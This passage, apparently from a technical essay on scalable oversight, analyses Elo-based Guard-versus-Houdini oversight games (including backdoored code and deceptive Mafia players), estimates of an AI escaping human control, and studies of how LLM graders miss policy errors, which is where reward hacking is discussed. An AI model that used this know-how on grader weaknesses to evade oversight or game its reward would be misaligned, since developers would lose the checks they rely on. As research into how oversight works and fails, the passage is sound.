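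|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 24.0% | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 25.0% | 57.7% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 21.0% | 55.7% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 16.8% | 52.0% | 93.2% |

The general gap is 400 in every cell, but success ranges from under 2% to 94%. Most of that variation comes from the Guard's advantage, which is a property of the game. The number of stages matters much less.

In the column without an advantage, each model has the same rating in both roles, as it would if one capability number served for everything. Each added stage makes the result worse, and Engels and colleagues prove that a single stage is always best in this case. So nested oversight, one of the main hopes for controlling very capable systems, can only help if a model's strength as an overseer differs from its strength as an adversary, at least while the Elo formula holds and the slopes are equal. Anyone who plans to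 rely on it therefore can't also assume that one general capability score is enough.

Chains help most when both the general gap and the Guard's advantage are large. With a gap of 1,500 and an advantage of 1,100, one stage succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of eight or nine succeeds 96% of the time. When the game is extremely hard for the Houdini, the best number of stages approaches d × ln(10) / 400, where d is the general gap. For a gap of 1,500, that is about 8.6.

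### Success at 400 points

Engels and colleagues then apply this calculation to the fitted lines for their own games. With 400 general points between the first Guard and the final Houdini, Debate is highest at 51.7%, followed by Mafia at 13.5%, Backdoor Code at 10.0% and Wargames at 9.4%.

These rates are extrapolated from the lines. The games had no chains, and no Guard in them faced a Houdini 400 points above it, because the models span only 274 points. The rates assume that every model lies exactly on its line, that neither line flattens out, and that the overseers use the best number of stages. They also depend on where the chain starts, because the two slopes differ in every game.

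A judge who picks a side at random in Debate is right half the time, so oversight by debate at 51.7% would be hardly better than chance, even though that figure is much higher than those for the other games. Comparing the figures directly is unfair, as Engels and colleagues more or less say when they note that random players almost never win the other games.

For Mafia, that remark seems wrong. The villagers get two votes before the Mafia can win. If the game opens with a night, the first vote is among five players and the second among three. If each vote removed a random player, the villagers would win with probability 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3, or about 47%, far above the forecast of 13.5%. Multiplying several stages together can't explain the difference, because the calculation could have used a single stage. A much stronger Mafia player may be able to talk villagers into voting worse than they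 would at random, or the fitted lines, extended beyond the data, may underestimate how often weak villagers win.

How the best number of stages changes with the gap also depends on the game. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, it increases as the gap widens. In Backdoor Code, two stages are best for a middle range of gaps, but a single stage is best for larger ones because the Houdini's steeper line eventually overtakes the Guard's. Dividing the gap into equal stages is best when the slopes are equal, but when they differ, some stages are harder than others and uneven spacing could do somewhat better.

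Engels and colleagues have a larger use for such numbers in mind. With realistic games, they write, the calculation could estimate the probability p that a very powerful AI system escapes human control. They call it the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have put an upper limit on the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. If society runs this risk again and again, the number of rounds until the chance of still having control falls to one half is

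ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 10% this is about 7 rounds, and for p = 1% about 69. An estimate used this way would need to be far more accurate than an extrapolation from 14 models can be.

### How far the curves can be trusted

Engels and colleagues have a good defence against much of this, because they never claimed that one curve fits everything. They fit a separate line for each game and role, and say the differences between the lines suggest that real oversight will be just as varied. They claim that general Elo still predicts domain Elo within a game, as it does for both roles in Mafia. A developer could therefore use its existing models to measure the two slopes for its own oversight method, then forecast how the method will fare with better models.

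This is a reasonable way to use a general score, and much better than inferring a safety margin from a leaderboard. But the developer must first run the oversight method on many pairs of models. That gives direct measurements for those pairs, so the general score is useful only for models the developer hasn't tested.

The double ReLU is also most worrying for those models. It allows any line to flatten, but data from the rising section don't show how close the plateau is. If the Guards' line in Mafia flattened just above 1,377 while the Houdinis' line kept rising, the forecast would turn from good to bad, with no sign of it in the fitted data. In Backdoor Code, the forecast would turn from bad to good if the Houdinis' line flattened while the Guards' line kept rising. Extending the straight line is the simplest guess, but it isn't enough for a safety case.

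Another limit is that Engels and colleagues used prompts to make their adversaries, the Houdinis, deceptive. They would have preferred to train them, which they accept would give a more realistic test, but many of the models are proprietary and outsiders can't fine-tune them.

This is a serious omission for reward hacking, because a policy in training gets long practice against its grader, while the Houdini lines describe models that have never practised. The flat line in Wargames may show only that general ability doesn't make an unpractised model better at the role, and practice might still help. The same may be true of Backdoor Code, where greater general ability didn't help models get working backdoors past the Guard. Engels and colleagues list reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a model on people's preferences, among the more realistic games they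 would like to see tested next.

Multiplying the chances of success along a chain also assumes that the stages are independent. Engels and colleagues warn that dependence between real stages could make errors either better or worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses a closely related problem in safety assessments that combine many probability estimates, such as the chance that the next AI agent will answer a certain type of question honestly. It argues that existing oversight methods don't deal satisfactorily with estimates whose errors are correlated.

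Every stage's success rate is calculated from the same two fitted lines, so an error in either line can affect every stage, and adding stages doesn't average it out. If the lines predict a 90% success rate at each of three stages, the predicted success rate for the whole chain is 73%. If the true rate at each stage is 80%, because the Guard's line is slightly too high everywhere, the chain succeeds only 51% of the time.

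### Responses in 2026

Later papers have mostly cited the framework as background. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes it as a study of how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap between overseer and model. This states the aim accurately but omits how much the answer differs between games. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), which is about deception in negotiations between models of unequal ability, notes that the relationship between general ability and oversight varies considerably by task, and that some games favour the overseer while others favour the model under oversight.

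*Thinking Out Loud* also cites work by Yang and colleagues on strong models with weaker supervisors, where deception grew as the capability gap widened. This supports using the gap to predict deception, and it fits a game like Mafia, where the Houdini's line slopes upwards. But it doesn't show that the same gap would produce the same amount of deception in another task.

*Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues that empirical curves of this sort lack a principled account of how to allocate oversight, and offers its own theory to provide one. The criticism is a little harsh, since choosing the best number of stages is already a rule for allocating oversight. But that rule is only as reliable as the slopes it uses, which so far come from games.

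Measurements from real use may be slow to arrive. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

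## When ratings can predict who beats whom

Whether ratings like those of the Guards and Houdinis can reproduce a table of win rates depends on how the win rates relate to each other. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case where they fail. If rock, paper and scissors play each other equally often, each wins half its games, so Elo gives them equal ratings and predicts a 50% chance for every match. But the outcome of every match is certain, and more games wouldn't improve the prediction.

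### The cycle condition

The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), also written logit p. They are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. In the Elo formula, the log-odds that one player beats another equal the difference between their ratings divided by 174.

In Elo, the win rates of A against B and B against C determine the predicted win rate of A against C. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each match. Elo multiplies these odds and predicts that A beats C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, no three ratings can reproduce all three win rates.

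Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the exact condition. Elo ratings can reproduce every win probability if and only if, for every three players i, j and k,

logit P(i beats j) + logit P(j beats k) + logit P(k beats i) = 0

Ratings always satisfy this condition, because each player's rating is added once and subtracted once in the sum. Conversely, if the condition holds, you can construct ratings that fit by giving one player a rating of 0 and every other player its log-odds of beating that one. In the example above, the sum is 1.10 + 1.10 − 0.41 = 1.79, so no set of ratings can match all three log-odds.

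Balduzzi and colleagues tried Elo on seven versions of AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. Three of these programs form a cycle. V is a version of AlphaGo with a network that estimates who is winning, and P is a version with a network that proposes moves.

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo | Elo with an added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| V beats P | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| P beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
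| Zen beats V | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings predict the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. They give P a 59% chance of beating V, but P beats V only 30% of the time. A more extreme case has since appeared in Go, where an adversary beats superhuman programs but loses to human amateurs.

### Multidimensional Elo

The last column of the table comes from an extension that Balduzzi and colleagues call multidimensional Elo. In its simplest form, each player i has a rating r_i and two further numbers, a_i and b_i:

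log-odds that i beats j = r_i − r_j + (a_i × b_j − b_i × a_j)

The first part is ordinary Elo. The part in brackets is the interaction, which depends on the particular pair. Swapping i and j reverses its sign, so the two players' chances still add up to 100%.

The numbers a_i and b_i can be treated as the coordinates of an arrow for player i. The bracket then equals the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from i's arrow to j's. Rock-paper-scissors can be modelled by setting all three ratings to 0 and giving each player an arrow of length 2, with scissors pointing at 0°, paper at 120° and rock at 240°. Scissors' log-odds of beating paper are then 2 × 2 × sin 120° = 3.46, or a 97% chance of winning. Paper has the same advantage over rock, and rock over scissors. Longer arrows would bring these chances closer to 100%.

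Across all eight Go programs, the extension reduced the error from 0.85 to 0.35. This error is the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and actual win rates, so a typical miss shrank from about 11 percentage points to about 5. Some improvement was expected because the extension uses three numbers per program instead of one to fit 28 win rates. But no set of ordinary ratings could have predicted the right favourite in all three matches of the cycle.

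Adding more pairs of numbers lets the formula capture more patterns. With enough pairs it can reproduce any table, but then it no longer summarises the table.

### Many skills can still make one number

A defender of general scores might answer that capability was never supposed to be a single skill. Suppose we measure maths, coding and persuasion separately, and combine them with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The predicted log-odds between two models would then be

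(0.5 × maths_i + 0.3 × coding_i + 0.2 × persuasion_i) − (0.5 × maths_j + 0.3 × coding_j + 0.2 × persuasion_j)

Each bracket is one number per model, so this is ordinary Elo again, and the cycle condition still applies. Balduzzi and colleagues make this point about weighted sums of any number of skills. It also holds for more elaborate formulas, as long as they combine a model's skills into a single score that doesn't depend on the opponent.

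A rating that goes beyond one number has to let the value of a skill depend on the opponent. Multidimensional Elo does this by multiplying a player's skill, a_i, by a weight, b_j, that depends on the opponent. Poker gives a plausible example. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten models each played 20,000 hands against every other model. GPT-5 mini lost the most chips overall, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview. GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands when it acted first, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview folded to such raises more often than any other model. Raising this indiscriminately is a bad strategy against most opponents but works against one that folds too readily.

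Graders could differ in the same way. Skill at checking arithmetic helps a grader a lot against a policy that makes arithmetic mistakes, but very little against one that gets the arithmetic right and answers a different question.

### The two-by-two test

Graders and policies have different roles, so the condition needs adapting. Let a grader's catch rate be the share of a policy's wrong answers that it rejects, which is one minus its false positive rate. Separate ratings for the two sides predict

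logit(catch rate) = grader's rating − policy's rating

*RankJudge* (2026) rates judges in this way, with test items in place of policies. Graders don't compete against other graders here, so there are no cycles of three. The shortest loop goes from one grader to a policy, on to a second grader, then to a second policy and back. Write P12 for grader 1's catch rate against policy 2, and so on. If the ratings fit, then

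logit P11 + logit P22 − logit P12 − logit P21 = 0

because each of the four ratings again enters once with a plus and once with a minus. If the sum is zero for every two graders and every two policies, ratings that reproduce the whole table exist. We can find them by setting grader 1's rating to 0 and reading the others off its row and the first policy's column.

Here is an illustrative table of catch rates:

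| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Grader B | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The sum is logit 0.9 + logit 0.8 − logit 0.4 − logit 0.5 = 2.20 + 1.39 + 0.41 − 0, or about 4.0. Grader A is much better against policy 1, and grader B against policy 2.

Balduzzi and colleagues show that fitted Elo ratings reproduce each player's total win rate. Each grader's catch rates on the two policies add up to 1.3, so with equal amounts of data the graders get the same rating. The fitted ratings predict that either grader will catch 70% of policy 1's wrong answers and 60% of policy 2's. A developer relying on them would think the choice of grader made no difference, but the wrong choice would cut the catch rate by half or nearly half.

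Forecasts are even worse. Suppose the developer has tested every pair except grader B against policy 2. Ratings fitted to the other three results predict log-odds of 0 − 0.41 − 2.20 = −2.6, a catch rate of 7%. The true rate is 80%. The error in the log-odds equals the interaction of 4.0.

Not every interaction is this harmful. Suppose grader A had catch rates of 0.9 and 0.6, and grader B had 0.8 and 0.2. The sum would be about −1.0, so Elo ratings still wouldn't fit, but A would be better against both policies and policy 1 would be easier for both graders to catch. We could remove this interaction by changing the scale. If we replace 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 with 0, 1, 2 and 3, A leads by exactly 1 against both policies. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a psychology paper, explains that a change of scale can remove an interaction if its lines on a graph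 don't cross, but not if they do. In genetics, *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* gives the example of a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another, whatever the scale.

In the original table the lines do cross. Any scale that preserves order puts 0.9 above 0.5 and 0.8 above 0.4, so the sum of the two differences is positive on every such scale. Stretching c therefore cannot remove the reversal of graders.

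Measured catch rates will rarely give a sum of exactly zero, so the test needs a fair amount of data. With 50 wrong answers for each pair, the standard error of the sum in this example is about 0.7, so chance could easily produce a sum of 1, but not 4. Small samples can also create false cycles. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had eight models play 31,472 games of Werewolf, a relative of Mafia, the full data contained no cycles, but samples of 1,000 games from the same data contained about two cycles each.

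A bigger table also allows more tests. With 14 models in each role, as in the oversight games of Engels and colleagues, 169 of these sums can vary independently.

### Games without cycles

Elo can fail even in games without cycles. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes such failures in transitive games, where A usually beats C whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C.

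In their example, player 1 narrowly beats both of the others, and player 2 easily beats player 3. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of its games against each opponent, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 should rank first, but its average win rate is 55%, while player 2's is (45% + 95%) / 2 = 70%. When everyone plays everyone equally often, Elo ranks players by average win rate, so it ranks player 2 first. The fitted ratings give player 2 a 61% chance of beating player 1, but its real chance is 45%.

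*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) distinguishes two conditions that help explain this. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that a higher-ranked player wins at least half its games against a lower-ranked one. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the higher-ranked player to do at least as well as the lower-ranked one against every opponent. The example meets the weak condition but not the strong one, because player 2 does far better than player 1 against player 3. For graders, the strong condition means that they keep the same order against every policy, as the strong claim requires.

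Bertrand and colleagues handle the example by giving each player a strength and a consistency. The log-odds of a win are then the difference in strength multiplied by both players' consistencies, so an inconsistent player's chance of winning stays close to 50% against every opponent. Player 1 can therefore be the strongest player while winning only slightly more than half the time.

Vadori and Savani (2023) prove in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* that a game without ties is transitive exactly when one score per player is enough to pick the favourite in every match. Elo finds such a score if we first transform the win rates so that narrow and crushing wins count almost equally. Such a score may be enough for a developer who only wants to know which of two players is more likely to win, but not for one who needs a safety margin.

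This error does not occur with graders and policies when the table is complete. If grader A catches more than grader B against every policy, and every pair has the same amount of data, A has a higher total and therefore a higher rating. If the table has gaps, A's rating may not be higher.

### Copies of a player

Ratings also depend on who else is being rated. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that whenever the log-odds violate the cycle condition, the final ratings depend on how often each pair plays. Any fixed schedule that connects all the players still leads to one set of ratings. The ratings therefore settle as usual, and a reader can't tell from them that a different schedule would have produced different ones.

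Adding near-copies of a player changes the schedule in this way. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) consider three players in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Fitting Elo to these three results gives A a 78% chance against C, which is already too low. With ten copies of B, the many close games against B outweigh the one lopsided match, and the prediction falls to 63% even though A and C have not changed.

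Adding a copy of a policy can change which grader is rated higher. Graders A and B had equal ratings in the table above. Suppose the developer adds a second policy that behaves just like policy 1, perhaps a checkpoint saved a few steps later in the same training run. A's average catch rate is now 73% and B's is 60%, so A gets the higher rating. If the developer duplicates policy 2 instead, B leads by 70% to 57%. Training runs produce dozens of checkpoints, so it is easy to include near-copies by mistake.

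Lanctot and colleagues point out that multidimensional Elo doesn't solve the problem. Balduzzi and colleagues solve it with Nash averaging, which scores each player against a mixture of opponents that nobody can beat on average. Copies of an opponent share a single opponent's weight in the mixture. Lanctot and colleagues object that the method can ignore most of the available tasks and that its scores can depend heavily on which players are included. Ignoring most tasks matters less for reward hacking, because training also pushes a policy towards the few places where its grader is weak.

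A rating is relative to the pool it was computed in, so the difference between ratings from two pools has no clear meaning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits a separate set of ratings for each evaluator and warns that ratings from different arenas "cannot simply be subtracted". A policy rated 1,400 on one leaderboard and a grader rated 1,400 on another might differ in strength by any amount.

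### When interactions are small

Ratings can still predict the untested pair well when the interaction is small, because the prediction error equals the interaction. If the interaction is 0.2 instead of 4.0, the predicted catch rate can be wrong by at most 5 percentage points.

Bertrand and colleagues measured how quickly Elo's predictions get worse by mixing an artificial game that Elo fits perfectly with a purely cyclic one. On results held back from fitting, Elo's error was almost zero for the perfect game. Its predictions were typically off by 10 percentage points when the cyclic game made up a quarter of the mixture, and by 19 when it made up half. On the half-and-half mixture, their own method was barely better than Elo with two numbers per player, but with four it was typically off by only 5 points.

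Tang and colleagues tested eight datasets, including chess, tennis, Go and Chatbot Arena votes, and rejected the Elo model's assumptions for all of them. *Inclusion Arena* (2025) found signs of possible cycles in Chatbot Arena votes, and less sign of them in votes collected inside ordinary apps. But with enough data, a statistical test can detect departures from the model too small to matter for prediction.

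Tang and colleagues therefore also compared how well different methods predicted the next result. They used a loss that is 0.693 for always predicting 50% and lower for better predictions. On Chatbot Arena, Elo scored 0.6607 and a version with a vector for each model scored 0.6611. The vector version had plenty of data to learn from, with nearly 1.5 million votes on 129 models. The effects of particular pairings on voters' preferences are probably small on average, and Elo is a sensible way to summarise those votes.

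The result was different for Hearthstone, a card game in which some types of deck are strong against particular others. Elo scored 0.6898, barely better than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%. The vector version scored 0.6847, improving on that baseline by about two and a half times as much as Elo did.

Elo has an advantage when data are sparse, even if its assumptions are wrong, because a richer model has more parameters to learn and makes more errors while learning them. This is why Elo remained competitive with richer models in sports and online games, where each player meets only a tiny fraction of the others. A developer choosing between a few graders, however, can collect thousands of graded answers for every pair of policy and grader. That is enough to estimate the interactions directly, at least for policies that already exist.

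## Grading skill by domain, by problem and by policy

The catch rates in those tables were illustrative, but studies of real graders also find large differences of this kind. Many arise because grading an answer and producing one are different skills. Grading skill is how well a grader distinguishes a specified policy's right outputs from its wrong ones in a specified domain. A general capability score mostly measures how well a model solves problems, so anyone who ranks graders by it assumes that the better solver is also the better grader.

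### Easy to check, hard to solve

Some answers are far easier to check than to produce. Solving a Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a finished grid only means looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Other answers are no easier to check than to produce. Someone who doesn't know when two countries signed a treaty can't tell whether a stated year is right, however long they look at it.

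Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, use this difference by giving a model an arbitrary answer to check before it solves the problem. In one example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. A hasty solver says that the ball costs 10 cents. If the model first checks a suggested price of $1 for the ball, it finds that the bat would cost $2 and the pair $3. Writing out both conditions in this way makes the right answer of 5 cents easier to find. The method helped much more on two sets of maths problems than on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, which also require specialist knowledge.

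In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared nine kinds of task using 37 models. Models graded well relative to how well they solved on Sudoku, logic puzzles and two sets of maths problems. They did relatively worse on common sense, social science and natural science, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. They also did relatively worse on matrix multiplication, which Lu and colleagues say has no shortcut for checking. That is slightly too strong, because a faster randomised check exists, but a language model would probably multiply the matrices again.

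Graders also differ in how well their skill carries over between domains. *SLMJury* (2026) tested 16 judges on eight benchmarks and found that the difference between a judge's accuracy on maths and on general questions ranged from under 10% to nearly 40% across model families. The paper attributes most of the spread between judges to this difference rather than to parameter count. A developer who picks a judge for its maths results could therefore get one that grades other subjects poorly.

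### Harder problems and stronger policies

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated the effects of the problem, the policy and the grader. (This is not the Zhou who trained a model on its own verdicts.) They had GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters grade one another's answers and their own without an answer key. The test set had 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 problems in natural-language reasoning, such as drawing logical conclusions from a short passage. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and they measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate across all 15 models.

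On easier problems, graders accepted more of the right answers but didn't consistently reject more of the wrong ones. This is probably because graders often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a grader that gets the problem wrong will reject a right answer. In 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a right answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake.

Grading by comparison can even be worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the grader always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every right answer. When the policy is also wrong, both models have picked from the same two wrong options, so they match, and the grader accepts, about half the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects, is (0% + 50%) / 2 = 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. With ten options,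 the models would match one time in nine, and balanced accuracy would be 44%. Zhou and colleagues found grading below 50% on hard reasoning problems, some of which had three options.

The policy's strength mainly affected how easily graders could spot its errors. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the drop was not simply due to the models failing on different problems. Weak models' wrong solutions more often contained visible slips, such as a contradiction, an arithmetic mistake or a missing final answer. Strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B may also share some errors, which would enlarge this drop, but nearly all graders showed the same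 pattern.

This supports half of the gap score, because the false positive rate rises with the policy's strength. But the grader can still accept fewer wrong answers in total, since a stronger policy makes fewer errors. If Llama-3.1-8B solved 40% of a set of problems and Qwen3-32B solved 85%, then at these rates the grader would accept about 19 wrong answers per 100 problems from Llama (60 × 0.32) and 12 from Qwen (15 × 0.83).

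The grader's own solving ability is a less reliable guide. Averaged over all problems, grading skill rose almost linearly with solving ability, but the relation changed with difficulty. On maths problems with a success rate of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. At medium difficulty, the correlations between solving and grading skill were above 0.9. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything but differed by about 0.1 in balanced accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from the ability to notice subtle mistakes in a convincing solution, which solving the problem doesn't test.

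A better grader may therefore help least when the policy is strong. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as filters for maths answers. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the answers came from stronger models, because both graders missed more errors. The advantage also shrank on very easy and very hard problems. Today's leading models are far stronger than GPT-4o, so the difficulty at which graders stop improving has probably moved.

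### Verifier gain

A grader's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct, can be misleading. Suppose a policy gets 90% of problems right. A grader that accepts every answer is 90% accurate but useless as a filter. Another grader accepts 85% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so its accuracy is only 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 84.5%. But 97.5% of the answers it accepts are right, which makes it a good filter.

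Lu and colleagues therefore use a measure called verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − policy's accuracy

precision = accuracy × true positive rate / pass rate

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and accuracy in both lines means the policy's accuracy. If a developer keeps sampling answers until the grader accepts one, precision is roughly the chance that the accepted answer is right, and verifier gain is the improvement over taking the policy's first answer. In the example, the gain is 0 for the grader that accepts everything and 7.5 percentage points for the other. Lu and colleagues tested verifier gain on 144 pairs of models, resampling up to ten times, and it predicted the actual improvement well.

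They then compared how models graded their own answers, those from their own family and those from other families. The gains were smallest for a model's own answers and largest for other families' answers. As models became better solvers, they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Reasoning training made Qwen3 models much better at solving problems and at grading other families' answers, but it also made them accept more of their own errors.

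One explanation is that the newer models already check their work while solving, which leaves little for a second check by the same model to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

However, family may matter less than these comparisons suggest. When a strong model grades itself, the policy is strong too, whereas the figure for other families is an average over policies of very different strengths. A strong policy has less room for improvement, since one that is 90% accurate can't gain more than 10 points. Its errors are also harder to spot, as Zhou and colleagues found. Both effects would make self-grading look worse even if no model favoured its own answers.

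Family names are also a rough guide to how alike two models are. The DeepSeek models in Lu and colleagues' study, for example, are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, but they count as a separate family. Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the models' solutions were, and found that graders accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. *MA-Bench* (2026) had judges grade planning briefs item by item, and no judge favoured its own family by more than 0.03, perhaps because narrow questions leave less room for favouritism.

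### Shared errors

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure the overlap in two models' errors directly. Their measure is CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

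On a multiple-choice question, observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each picks according to the probabilities it assigns. To calculate it, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add up the products, and average over all questions. For expected agreement, let a and b be the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option. With k options per question,

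expected agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (k − 1)

The last term assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree only as much as independent models would, and the maximum is 1.

If two fully confident models each get 70 of 100 four-option questions right, their expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. Suppose both are right on 60 questions and both wrong on 20, and they choose the same wrong option on 15 of those 20. They then agree on 75 questions, so CAPA is (0.75 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.48. If they never chose the same wrong option, CAPA would be 0.17. An older measure, error consistency, counts only whether each model is right or wrong, so it is 0.52 in both cases. Whether the models' wrong answers match matters for graders that compare answers, because such a grader accepts a wrong answer only when its own answer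 is wrong in the same way.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions, again without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own (average correlation 0.84). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

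The 0.84 overstates the bias, because accurate models tend to resemble strong judges and also deserve higher scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, with most of the larger judges towards the lower end. They accept that this doesn't prove similarity causes the higher scores, but there is a plausible mechanism. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, by accepting wrong answers they would have given too. Judges underrate more accurate models, whose right answers they can't always recognise.

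Two equally accurate graders can differ widely in how many of a policy's errors they accept. For example, a policy answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong. Two graders answer the same questions, and each also gets 20 wrong. Each grader accepts the policy's answer whenever it matches its own. Grader A gets 15 of the policy's 20 missed questions wrong too, so it accepts 15 wrong answers. Grader B accepts only 4, as we would expect if its errors were independent of the policy's.

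| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions solved | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Wrong answers caught | 5 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right answers rejected | 5 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Verifier gain | 3 points | 14 points |
| CAPA with the policy | 0.69 | 0 |

Graders A and B have the same solving accuracy and the same grading accuracy, so their gap to the policy is the same on either measure. But A accepts 75% of the policy's wrong answers and B accepts 20%. Another policy with the same accuracy might share its errors with B instead. B would then accept more wrong answers than A, and this reversal would fail the two-by-two test.

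Shared errors also undermine forecasts that assume a constant gap. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. The more accurate models had more similar errors. A better policy and a better grader may therefore make more of the same errors, even if the gap between them stays the same.

Adding judges also helps less than it might seem to, because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, those ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)).

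Differences in knowledge can make a small model useful for training a larger one. Goel and colleagues trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion, which had already been trained on the task. Across 12 pairs and 15 tasks, the larger models improved more when their errors overlapped less with those of the smaller ones (correlation −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy). Despite having more parameters, the larger models were less accurate at first, averaging 75.1% against the smaller models' 79.2%. After training, they averaged 82.5%.

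To find out where the improvement came from, Goel and colleagues also trained the larger models on correct labels. On the questions that these models still got wrong but the smaller models got right, the larger models trained on the smaller models' labels were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to complementary knowledge, meaning knowledge present in the smaller model but not in the larger one. Some of it may be luck, since two training runs rarely fail on exactly the same questions.

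### What the grader can see

A grader given the right answer can outperform a much stronger one without it. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, and added 40 questions on maths and reasoning. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six models, and five of those models then judged the same answers. The results below show agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

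| Judge | Questions | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Those it answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Those it got wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Those it answered correctly | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Those it got wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o was the much stronger solver, answering 68% of the finance questions correctly to Qwen's 46%. But without a reference, it graded little better than chance on questions it couldn't answer, while Qwen with an expert reference graded fairly well on all of them. The two judges failed on different questions, so these results aren't perfectly comparable, but Krumdick and colleagues confirm that a small judge with a reference can grade the same answers better than GPT-4o without one.

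The reference has to be right. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, deliberately wrong references reduced the judges' average agreement from 0.46 to 0.21. References can also be wrong by accident. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 that GPT-4 had written for a popular benchmark and found 15 with a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that even strong judges often fail to follow a correct reference when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

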